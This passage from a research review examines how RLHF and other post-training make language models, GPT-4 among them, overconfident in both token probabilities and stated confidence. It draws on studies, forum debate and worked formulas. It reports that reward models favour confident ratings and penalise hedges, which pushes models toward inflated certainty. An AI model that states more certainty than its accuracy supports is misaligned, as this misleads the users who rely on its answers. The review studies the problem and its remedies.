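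OpenAI published no calibration plot for a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet PPO. Without one, several very different histories fit the same two numbers. The middle column here is invented:

| Possible history | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO causes nearly all the damage | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| Supervised fine-tuning causes nearly all the damage | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
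| PPO repairs some of the damage | 0.007 | 0.110 | 0.074 |

The first history is the most plausible on theoretical grounds, since supervised fine-tuning generally keeps the log loss and PPO does not. But supervised fine-tuning could also cause overconfidence. Its datasets are small compared with the pretraining data, and repeated training on a small dataset can increase a model's confidence without making it more accurate on new questions. People who write demonstrations also tend to give definite answers, even to questions the model is unsure about.

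The plots therefore support the claim that GPT-4's calibration got worse over post-training as a whole, but not the narrower claim that RLHF was the cause. Anthropic's experiment makes RLHF a more likely cause, because Anthropic had skipped the supervised stage and its policies were still badly calibrated.

To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers need a version of the model for each one. They can produce these versions by training open models themselves. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) plots the calibration on MMLU of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, next to versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO, and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt and favours those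 that do better than the group's average. Such an experiment can show what each method does to a small open model, but it cannot show which one caused the change in GPT-4, because the effect also depends on the data and on how far the training goes.

### Exam scores and TruthfulQA

OpenAI's other comparisons of GPT-4 before and after RLHF help to show whether the calibration error came from higher confidence or from lower accuracy.

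In an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI compares the two models on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The average score was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. OpenAI concludes that post-training did not substantially change what the model could do. The stable average hides large changes in both directions, with 13 scores rising and 15 falling:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
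|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| MKSAP (medicine) | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Many of these differences are probably noise, since the exams are short. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the rise from 20% to 32% means three more correct answers.

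OpenAI writes in the launch post that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". The average exam score therefore seems to have stayed the same partly because OpenAI worked to protect it. OpenAI mentions no similar effort to protect calibration. Such an effort might have prevented some of the loss.

If accuracy on MMLU also stayed about the same, the higher calibration error must come mainly from higher confidence. But the exam results are imperfect evidence that it did, because OpenAI had the model write an explanation for each exam question before choosing a letter, whereas the calibration plots use the probabilities the model assigned to the letters. Post-training might leave accuracy unchanged when the model can reason in writing but lower it when the model has to answer immediately.

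The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but it did much better after RLHF. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose the answer that you can, rather than the proverb's answer that you can't. OpenAI notes that it did not check whether the RLHF training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain might come from the model having seen them.

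The same post-training therefore improved GPT-4's accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions and worsened its calibration on another. Both can happen because human raters' rewards for rejecting a popular myth make the correct answer more probable but do not teach the model how much probability to give an answer it is unsure of. OpenAI did not publish calibration plots for TruthfulQA, where the large gain in accuracy could have offset a rise in confidence.

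### The released GPT-4 on medical questions

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, by researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the two versions of GPT-4 and found accuracy results less favourable to post-training. The base model scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the released model across 14 sets of questions. For example, on a four-option version of US medical licensing questions, it scored 86.1% with five solved examples, compared with 81.4% for the released model. OpenAI's own table shows a similar fall of about three points on MKSAP, a medical exam.

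The researchers asked for the answer letter without a written explanation, so their test resembles OpenAI's calibration test more than the exams do. They also included six MMLU subjects related to medicine and biology. With five solved examples, the base model averaged 89.9% on these and the released model averaged 87.0%.

A three-point loss of accuracy is too small to explain the whole rise in calibration error. If GPT-4's accuracy fell by 0.03 and its confidence stayed the same, its ECE would rise by about 0.03 when only top answers count, or about 0.015 when all options count. The actual rise was 0.067. Unless accuracy fell much further on OpenAI's subset than on these six subjects, the model's confidence must have risen too.

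In the paper's calibration result for the US medical licensing exam, 93% of answers were correct at an average probability of 0.96. The curve is labelled "GPT-4", which is the researchers' name for the publicly released model, while "GPT-4-base" is their name for the base model. The result therefore describes GPT-4 after post-training. The researchers had access to the base model but did not plot its calibration on this exam, so their figure cannot show how much calibration the model had lost.

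The three-point gap is small for a model whose calibration OpenAI had described as significantly hurt. This may be because the gap covers only one high-confidence group of answers, and less confident answers may have had larger errors. The questions, the prompt and perhaps the version of GPT-4 also differed. The researchers used only the probability of the selected answer, so the low error does not come from counting many unlikely options. Post-training seems to have left GPT-4 with usable answer probabilities on at least this kind of question.

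GPT-3.5 was far more overconfident on the same exam, and the researchers suggest that calibration may improve with scale. This is plausible, but two models that differ in many ways are weak evidence for it. In its discussion of TruthfulQA, OpenAI says it applied the same RLHF process to GPT-4 as to GPT-3.5. If the processes were similar, a model's overconfidence after post-training depends heavily on the pretrained model. GPT-4's rise in calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 is then a poor guide to how much calibration the models OpenAI and Anthropic have trained since 2023 lose. Measuring that would take a new before-and-after test for each model.

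## The 2023 forum dispute over what the GPT-4 plots measure

OpenAI published its two GPT-4 plots with little explanation, and readers soon disagreed about what they showed. Under the GPT-4 announcement on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, several commenters were alarmed that training meant to make the model more helpful and safer had made its calibration worse. Paul Christiano, the lead author of an influential 2017 paper on RLHF, replied that this was to be expected and did not mean the model had learned to lie.

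### Exaggerated confidence or token probabilities

One commenter guessed that RLHF was unintentionally training the model to lie. Another assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 a question and then asked how likely its answer was to be correct. On that assumption, the pretrained model gave the right probabilities and the post-trained model exaggerated them because that would earn a higher reward. This commenter found it disturbing that "alignment" had made the model worse at giving correct information.

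Christiano answered that this was a misreading. He had no inside information, but said that without further explanation "calibration" would almost always mean that the researchers had read the probabilities from the model's output distribution. He thought the exaggeration the commenter described would be a surprising result, and that OpenAI's researchers would probably treat it as a significant problem. He guessed that GPT-4 would be much worse at expressing its uncertainty in words, and that the versions before and after RLHF would do about equally well at this, though the later version might do modestly better with careful training. Tian and colleagues, among others, later tested stated confidence directly.

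OpenAI's caption supports Christiano more directly than the word's usual meaning does. It describes bins for the model's confidence in each of the options A to D. A model asked how sure it is of its answer would normally give one number per question, not four.

The commenter accepted the correction but still thought something was deeply wrong with RLHF, which now looked like a process that "consistently writes false data to memory". This complaint is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the model trying to deceive anyone. It is justified if RLHF destroys the pretrained model's information about which answers are doubtful, but too strong if RLHF only rescales that information.

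Other readers also drew quick conclusions about stated confidence from token probabilities. In a comment on the November 2023 LessWrong post *Are language models good at making predictions*, Tao Lin wrote that chat models were poorly calibrated when making predictions, while base models were perfectly calibrated in some cases. A user called dynomight asked whether the idea was that log loss calibrates single-token predictions, which then leads to calibrated percentages.

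Predicting text well does not necessarily make a model's stated confidence well calibrated. When a text lists exam questions with their answers, the token after "Answer:" is usually the correct letter, so a model that predicts the text well also answers well. But when someone writes how sure they are, the next token is whatever number that person chose, so a model that predicts those numbers perfectly is only as well calibrated as the people who wrote them.

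### Saying A and believing A

Christiano's main argument starts from a model that assigns an 80% probability to answer A and 20% to answer B. He would probably want this model to answer A every time, or better still "probably A". He would not generally want it to answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time.

The arithmetic supports him. In such cases, a model that chooses its answers in proportion to its probabilities is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while one that always says A is right 80% of the time.

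A pretrained model's probabilities describe what text is likely to come next. Christiano wrote that, with a suitable prompt, they give the model's subjective probabilities for the answer, or at least for the answer that would appear on the internet. After RLHF, the probabilities describe what to say to be rated highly, so he expected the model to put all its probability on the best response. He argued that for most agents, the probability of saying yes differs from how likely they think yes is to be correct. For example, someone who is 80% sure of a quiz answer will give the same answer each time, which doesn't mean they are certain.

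Christiano therefore did not regard the change as lying, since a person trying to be helpful would behave the same way. But he thought that the chat model, if asked to estimate a probability, would probably do worse than the pretrained model's token probabilities, though step-by-step reasoning could change this completely.

This account explains how the "ppo" plot could look bad without the model having become dishonest, but it does not show that users need the sharper probabilities. A developer who always takes the most probable answer from a calibrated model also gets 80% accuracy, and can still see from the 0.8 how doubtful the answer is. Another commenter wrote that asking the model for calibrated probabilities might recover them, but that it would still be good to know that training directly encouraged calibrated token probabilities.

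Taken literally, Christiano's prediction is also too strong for GPT-4. If the model had put all its probability on one option for every question, the plot would have bars only at 0 and 1. The "ppo" panel has bars in between, so post-training had moved GPT-4 only part of the way toward putting all its probability on one option.

The argument also depends on the model treating a single letter as a response for people to rate. RLHF rewards whole replies, and probably few of these are single-letter answers to exam questions. Some of the change in the letter probabilities may therefore be a side effect of training on other kinds of reply, and researchers could not predict the size of that effect from the reward alone.

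### Rewards and proper scoring rules

One commenter found it curious that RLHF does not seem to reduce to a proper loss on factual questions. Under a proper loss, given varied enough training data, the model's probability of saying yes would match the probability that yes is correct. The discussion also included a stronger version of this argument, that if a model can answer only yes or no, a good reward should normally depend only on whether the answer is true. Any remaining gap would then come from a failure to elicit the model's real probability or from a reward that did not favour true answers.

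Christiano agreed that RLHF probably does not amount to a proper scoring rule, even when the model is asked to quantify its uncertainty, because the learned reward function is poor at quantitative trade-offs. But he considered this separate from the plot.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that "yes" is correct for 60% of a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. If the policy says yes with probability q, its average reward is

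0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward keeps rising until q reaches 1, so even a reward that depends only on the truth pushes the policy to say yes every time. This is because the reward scores the model's answer, not the probability the model gave it. Log loss scores that probability and is lowest at q = 0.6.

Developers could use a proper scoring rule in reinforcement learning by having the model write down its confidence and scoring that number. With squared error, the penalty for a stated confidence s is (1 − s)² if the answer is right and s² if it is wrong. When the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for writing "60%", 0.33 for "90%" and 0.40 for "100%". A policy trained this way should learn to write "60%" almost every time. Its stated confidence would then be calibrated, but its token probabilities would not behave as they do in a pretrained model,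 because the probability of "60%" would be close to 1.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Christiano's comments on the plots leave out the penalty that usually keeps an RLHF policy close to the original model. With this penalty included, the best policy has an exact formula. Let pᵢ be the original model's probability for answer i, rᵢ the average reward for that answer and qᵢ the policy's probability. Training maximises

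Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where the second sum is the KL divergence and β is the strength of the penalty. Now define a distribution

q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for rᵢ and putting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β KL(q, q*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is q*.

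*Research questions about RLHF*, an unsigned set of research notes, gives the same formula but with 1/2 in place of 1/Z. This is evidently a mistake, since a factor of 1/2 would not generally make the probabilities add up to one. According to the notes, this policy still concentrates on answers that have a high reward and were already probable in the original model. They suggest that the resulting sharpness may cause the loss of calibration.

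As β approaches zero, q* puts all of its probability on the answer with the highest reward, which is the case Christiano described.

For a less extreme case, take four options with original probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and assume that these are calibrated. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward for each option equals its probability of being correct. With β = 0.2, r/β is then 5 times that probability:

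| Option | Original probability | exp(r/β) | Product | Policy | Policy at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20.09 | 12.05 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The policy is overconfident in A by 33 points, even though the reward was based only on factual accuracy and the penalty was applied. It is also more useful to someone who receives a single sampled answer, because that answer is now right 57% of the time instead of 42%. Raising the temperature to 2.5, the value in Anthropic's experiment, almost restores the original probabilities.

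A temperature of 2.5 also roughly restores other starting probabilities. If the original probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the policy's are 0.59, 0.27, 0.11 and 0.03, and the temperature change turns these into 0.39, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.12. This works because the reward acts much like a lower temperature here. If r/β were exactly 1.5 × ln(p), the policy would be proportional to p^2.5, which is the original model at a temperature of 0.4. In these examples r/β is 5p, which rises at roughly the same average rate as 1.5 × ln(p).

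The numbers match Anthropic's because β is 0.2. With β = 0.1, the same reward would require a temperature of about 4. The formula therefore shows how RLHF could cause damage that a single temperature largely repairs, but it does not predict a temperature of 2.5 for any real model.

The author of the notes also considers reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it averages over the original model's outputs instead of the policy's. The aim is to protect answers that the policy has nearly abandoned. The best policy then has the form

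qᵢ = pᵢ / (c − rᵢ / β)

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the same reward and β = 0.2, the first example gives about 0.86, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.03. The policy is still overconfident in A, by 26 points instead of 33.

Real training only approximates these optimal policies, because developers usually stop before reaching them and the policy chooses whole responses instead of single letters. The original model in the penalty has often already been through supervised fine-tuning. If that stage had made the model overconfident, the temperature would have to correct for both stages.

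### Rewards that favour a wrong answer

So far the reward has depended only on correctness. Human raters may also prefer an answer because it sounds convincing or matches a common belief. Suppose that in the first example option B earns a bonus for this reason, with everything else unchanged. A bonus of 0.8 adds 4 to r/β for B:

| Bonus for B | Policy (A, B, C, D) | Policy at T = 2.5 (A, B, C, D) |
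|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.61, 0.18, 0.11, 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.32, 0.09, 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.29, 0.71, 0.004, 0.004 | 0.36, 0.51, 0.06, 0.06 |

In this example, B overtakes A once the bonus exceeds about 0.62. With the larger bonus, the policy has a confidence of 0.71 in B, which is right 20% of the time. Changing the temperature can't put A back in first place, because it never changes the order of the options.

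Even the smaller bonus causes an error that temperature cannot remove. The odds of A against B are 3:1, as in the original model, but the odds of A against C have risen from 6:1 to about 73:1. A temperature high enough to correct the odds against C makes B too likely.

These cases make the complaint about false data in memory more precise. When the reward follows correctness, the policy's probabilities keep nearly all of the original model's information in compressed form, but when the reward favours a wrong answer strongly enough, they no longer show which answer the original model preferred. Anthropic found that one temperature largely fixed calibration on three evaluations, which suggests that its policies were mostly in the first situation on those tests.

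OpenAI reported no such test for GPT-4, but its accuracy results provide indirect evidence. The model loses a correct answer whenever a wrong option moves above the right one. GPT-4's average exam score barely changed after RLHF, and its accuracy on medical questions was only a few points lower. Unless many other answers changed from wrong to right, rewards for wrong answers probably did not move a wrong option above the right one on a large share of those questions.

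One LessWrong commenter drew a much broader conclusion, calling the loss of calibration a bad sign for alignment in general and arguing that alignment should leave calibration unchanged or improve it. In a separate discussion on the forum, another writer responded to a similar worry by arguing that no model is simply calibrated or uncalibrated, because the result depends on the questions. For any predictor that sometimes makes mistakes, a tester could collect the false statements to which it gives a probability above 0.5 and ask it to choose between each statement and its negation. The predictor would get every question wrong while being more than 50% confident in each answer.

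The objection is a good reason not to extend the MMLU result to every kind of question, but a weaker reason to doubt the result itself, since the pretrained GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated on the same questions. The objection would be stronger if OpenAI had selected questions that the post-trained model got wrong, but there is no sign of that in its report.

### The middle bins

One commenter thought Christiano's account made a lot of sense but pointed out that it did not explain why the 10–40% bins were much better calibrated after RLHF than the 60–90% bins. If RLHF makes the model overconfident, one might expect calibration to worsen about equally in every bin.

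Sharpening does not affect all bins equally. Take a calibrated model sharpened to a temperature of 0.4, and suppose that the three other options always share the remaining probability equally:

| Policy's probability for an option | How often the option is correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | +0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
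| 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

The errors are below 10 points in the four lowest-probability rows and above 20 points in the four highest. When four options are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25 at any temperature. Changing the temperature therefore has little effect on an option near 0.25 if the other options have similar probabilities, but it has a large effect on a clear favourite.

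The pattern depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If only two options are plausible, sharpening instead pushes their probabilities away from 0.5, and an option at 0.10 is correct 29% of the time. That 19-point error is as large as the error at 0.90. Real questions are a mix of both cases. In a bin around 0.40, the errors partly cancel, because the option is correct 31% of the time in the earlier case and 46% in the two-option case.

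The commenter's observation is therefore compatible with the partial sharpening that a KL penalty allows, though it fits badly with a model that always puts all its probability on one answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI 4 Introducing GPT-4* (2023), thought the second plot resembled the way people are miscalibrated. A lower temperature can produce that shape by itself, so the resemblance is little evidence that GPT-4 picked up human errors of judgement from its raters.

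### Bars above the diagonal

The "ppo" plot can also be read the opposite way, as showing that post-training made GPT-4 underconfident. The bars on the left of the plot are above the diagonal, so a reader who assumes they represent answers GPT-4 gave would conclude that it was right more often than its probabilities implied.

But most of the predictions on the left are for options that GPT-4 did not choose. If the probabilities of four options add up to one, the largest must be at least 0.25, so a bar below 0.25 contains no first choices. In the first example of a policy trained with a KL penalty, three of the four probabilities are too low, yet the model is badly overconfident in A, the only answer it would normally give.

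The direction of the error matters to a developer who uses the model's confidence to filter out unreliable answers. If GPT-4 were underconfident, the developer could discard answers below 0.80, and the rest would be right more often than their probabilities implied. With the sharpened model in the table above, an answer at 0.80 is right only 47% of the time. To keep only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right, the developer would have to set the threshold at about 0.994, or raise the temperature first.

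Both methods need labelled questions to find the right threshold or temperature, and both rely on lettered options. When a model invents a reference or a biographical detail in ordinary text, there are no lettered options whose probabilities a developer could check. Even Anthropic's pretrained models needed solved examples or extra training before they could judge their own written answers reasonably well.

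## Tests of the confidence that RLHF models state in words

Anthropic and OpenAI measured answer probabilities, which most people who use a chat model never see, so they ask the model if they want to know how sure it is. The confidence a model states can differ from its token probabilities, so a model with poorly calibrated answer probabilities may still state its confidence accurately. Several groups of researchers have tested whether models trained with RLHF that are poorly calibrated on one measure are also poorly calibrated on the other.

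### Stated confidence and sampled answers

Tian and colleagues tested five RLHF models in 2023: ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Each model answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models wrote short answers instead of picking from multiple-choice options, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

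Because many of these models' interfaces did not expose token probabilities, the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers per question. This estimate is coarse, since an answer with a true probability of 0.9 appears in all ten samples about 35% of the time and then counts as certain. The estimate is also too high on average when two answers are equally likely, because whichever appears more often makes up 62% of the samples on average. Doubling the samples for ChatGPT did not meaningfully improve its calibration, so sampling noise probably explains little of that model's overconfidence.

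The estimates for Claude also overstate its certainty, because Tian and colleagues kept its default top-p setting of 0.7. This setting limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7, so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.75 would appear in every sample.

For stated confidence, the researchers asked for a guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in the same reply. The table gives the ECE of both measures, before and after temperature scaling:

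| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.068 → 0.076 | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.234 → 0.084 | 0.451 → 0.317 | 0.389 → 0.256 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.024 → 0.038 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.201 → 0.084 | 0.445 → 0.334 | 0.350 → 0.156 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.079 | 0.049 → 0.059 | 0.216 → 0.149 | 0.265 → 0.103 | 0.432 → 0.304 | 0.440 → 0.134 |
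| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.089 | 0.072 → 0.071 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.204 → 0.054 | 0.409 → 0.368 | 0.345 → 0.115 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.071 → 0.067 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.196 → 0.053 | 0.405 → 0.361 | 0.386 → 0.172 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons before temperature scaling and in all 15 after it. The researchers fitted each temperature on a fifth of the questions and measured the error on the rest, so the improvement does not come from tuning on the test questions. But part of stated confidence's advantage after scaling may come from a limitation of the sampling method. If all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is exactly 1, which temperature scaling cannot lower, though it can lower a stated confidence of 0.95.

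Without scaling, the stated probabilities were often poorly calibrated. GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.201, barely better than the 0.219 from its sampled answers. It fell to 0.056 when the researchers asked for four guesses with a probability for each and counted the most probable guess as the answer. They compare this to experiments in psychology in which people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The improvement may also have a simpler cause, since the four probabilities should add up to no more than 1, which leaves less room for a very high one.

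The wording and order of the request also affected calibration. When ChatGPT gave its answer first and its probability in a second message, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, worse than the 0.256 from sampling. Step-by-step reasoning did not help. Phrases such as "likely" worked about as well as numbers, but only when they were converted into probabilities well. ChatGPT's phrases had an ECE of 0.166 on SciQ when they were converted using values from a survey of 123 people, and 0.064 when each phrase was assigned the accuracy it had on other questions.

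Better calibration did not always make the stated confidence more informative. Tian and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, which depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, after temperature scaling, confidence estimated from sampled answers had a better Brier score than stated confidence for four of the five models. Part of that advantage probably comes from accuracy, since the most common of ten answers should be right more often than a single guess.

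These results show that a model with overconfident answer probabilities can often state a better-calibrated confidence when asked. The researchers measured stated confidence only in models that had already gone through RLHF, so the results do not show how RLHF affected it. Their comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B covered only answer probabilities, which were generally worse calibrated in the chat version.

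### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence that models stated before and after preference training. They used two publicly available pairs of models. Preference training used PPO in one pair and DPO in the other. The models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonsenseQA and then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a range of scores, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top. The earlier versions had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates preference training better than OpenAI's two plots do.

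The researchers then trained their own PPO versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than after supervised fine-tuning. Their ECE results do not support this, since ECE was lower after PPO in 13 of the 24 comparisons. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, the ECE of Llama-3-8B fell from 0.437 to 0.257.

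The model had become more accurate without becoming less confident. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding the ECE to accuracy gives average confidence. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 0.548 to 0.739, and this sum rose from 0.985 to 0.996. The sum rose in all 24 comparisons. Confidence may not exceed accuracy in every bin of each comparison, but the consistent rise suggests that PPO raised stated confidence in all of them, and that ECE often fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

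The increases averaged only about one percentage point. There was little room for larger ones because, by the same calculation, average stated confidence after supervised fine-tuning was already between 86% and almost 100%. Most of these two models' verbal overconfidence arose before PPO.

### High confidence scores and reward models

Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores to responses that express more confidence. To test this, they used RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better, "chosen" response and a worse, "rejected" one. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating and attached a random rating to each response, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. A reward model could therefore score the same text twice, with only the rating changed.

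ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, gave the following results:

| Comparison | Response with the higher reward | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen or rejected response, no ratings | Chosen | 92% |
| Same chosen response, high or low rating | High rating | 97% |
| Same rejected response, high or low rating | High rating | 87% |
| Rejected response with a high rating or chosen response with a low one | Rejected | 59% |

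A good reward model should prefer a high rating on a correct answer, so the second row is not a problem. The third row shows the bias, and the last row shows that this bias can outweigh the quality of the response. All 15 models tested, including some DPO models that can serve as reward models, preferred high ratings on both kinds of response.

However, a rejected response is not necessarily wrong. In one example from the paper, a rejected answer about how to clean a car thoroughly reads as sensible advice and has a confidence rating of 2, so preferring a higher rating there is hardly a mistake. The bias also depended on the instruction. Without the instruction, ArmoRM preferred the high rating on only 53% of the rejected responses, and one of the DPO models preferred low ratings.

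A further training run gives better evidence that this bias affects the language model. None of the prompts in ordinary PPO asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model's preference for high ratings could have little direct effect. The researchers repeated the training with the same reward model but asked for a rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. When Llama-3-8B then answered without step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy and ECE added up to about 0.99 or more on all six sets of questions, so it must have rated its confidence 10 out of 10 nearly every time. The effect on Mistral-7B was smaller.

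### Two changes to PPO

The first of the two remedies, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained it further on the rated responses, using the loss

−ln σ( R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low) ) − ln σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) )

where R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the reward model prefers high ratings on chosen responses and low ratings on rejected ones. PPO then uses the corrected reward model.

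PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the rating from the response, obtains a reward r for the remaining text and compares it with a running average a of recent rewards. The adjusted reward is

r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a is 1. A response with a reward of 2 ends up with 2.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and with 1.4 if it stated 0.2. For a response with a reward of 0, the same two ratings give −0.8 and 0.6.

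Neither method requires the correct answers, so both are easy to apply. But they train the model to match its stated confidence to the reward model's estimate of quality rather than to whether the answer is correct. PPO-C is also not a proper scoring rule. Its adjustment is linear in s, so the model does best by writing 10 whenever its response will probably score above average and 0 otherwise, and it never gains by writing a value in between, such as 6.

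Both methods nevertheless worked well by ECE. PPO-C had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons and PPO-M in 23, with similar accuracy. The results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, without step-by-step reasoning, show how the improvement came about:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.937 | 0.582 |
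| PPO with requests for ratings | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.997 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.891 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.816 | 0.584 |

PPO-C cut the ECE by almost three quarters, but its AUROC of 0.584 was practically the same as after ordinary PPO. It lowered the model's confidence overall without making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence was still far too high on mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning, where the model was right about 10% of the time and had an ECE of 0.80.

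The two PPO methods mostly did not improve how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but applying the PPO-M idea to a DPO version of Mistral-7B did. On mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 and ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. So changing preference training can teach a model something about which answers to doubt.

### Hedges and plain answers

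Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how models express confidence in ordinary phrases, both confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" and hedges such as "maybe it's". They put MMLU questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. On average, 20% of responses contained confident phrasing and 14% contained a hedge. Confidently phrased answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, so the phrasing carried some information, but the models were far less accurate than their confident phrases implied.

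The researchers also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than confident phrases, while the RLHF version used more confident phrases than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way, although the chat version had supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF.

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, with replies in 30 common phrasings. They compared its average scores with how often people relied on each kind of reply in a trivia game:

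| Phrasing | Average reward | People who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's ...") | 4.03 | 86% |
| Confident ("I'm certain it's ...") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged ("I think it's ...") | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model strongly favoured plain answers, so it did not reward expressions of certainty in general. Human choices in its training data follow a similar pattern. Hedges appeared in 4.5% of the responses that annotators chose and 5.0% of those they rejected. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses. The differences were small, but the annotators seem to have disliked hedges more than they liked certainty.

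People relied on plain answers almost as often as on confident ones, so a model that leaves out hedges sounds confident even if it never says it is.

This can be reconciled with the finding that reward models score high ratings above low ones, because both results would occur if reward models penalised expressions of doubt. Leng and colleagues compared high ratings only with low ones, not with responses that had no rating. They would have found the same result whether the reward models lowered scores for "Confidence: 2" or raised them for "Confidence: 9".

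Zhou and colleagues also tried Anthropic's remedy of raising the temperature. Even at the maximum setting, the answering models used confident phrases more often than hedges. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, which concerned the probabilities of answer letters. Raising the temperature does not change which phrase is most probable, and it does not concentrate the hedges on wrong answers.

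### Confidence in a model's own answers

In June 2026, researchers at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz published a broader comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used MMLU and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each base model, its post-trained version with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained version with a chat template, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was:

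| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

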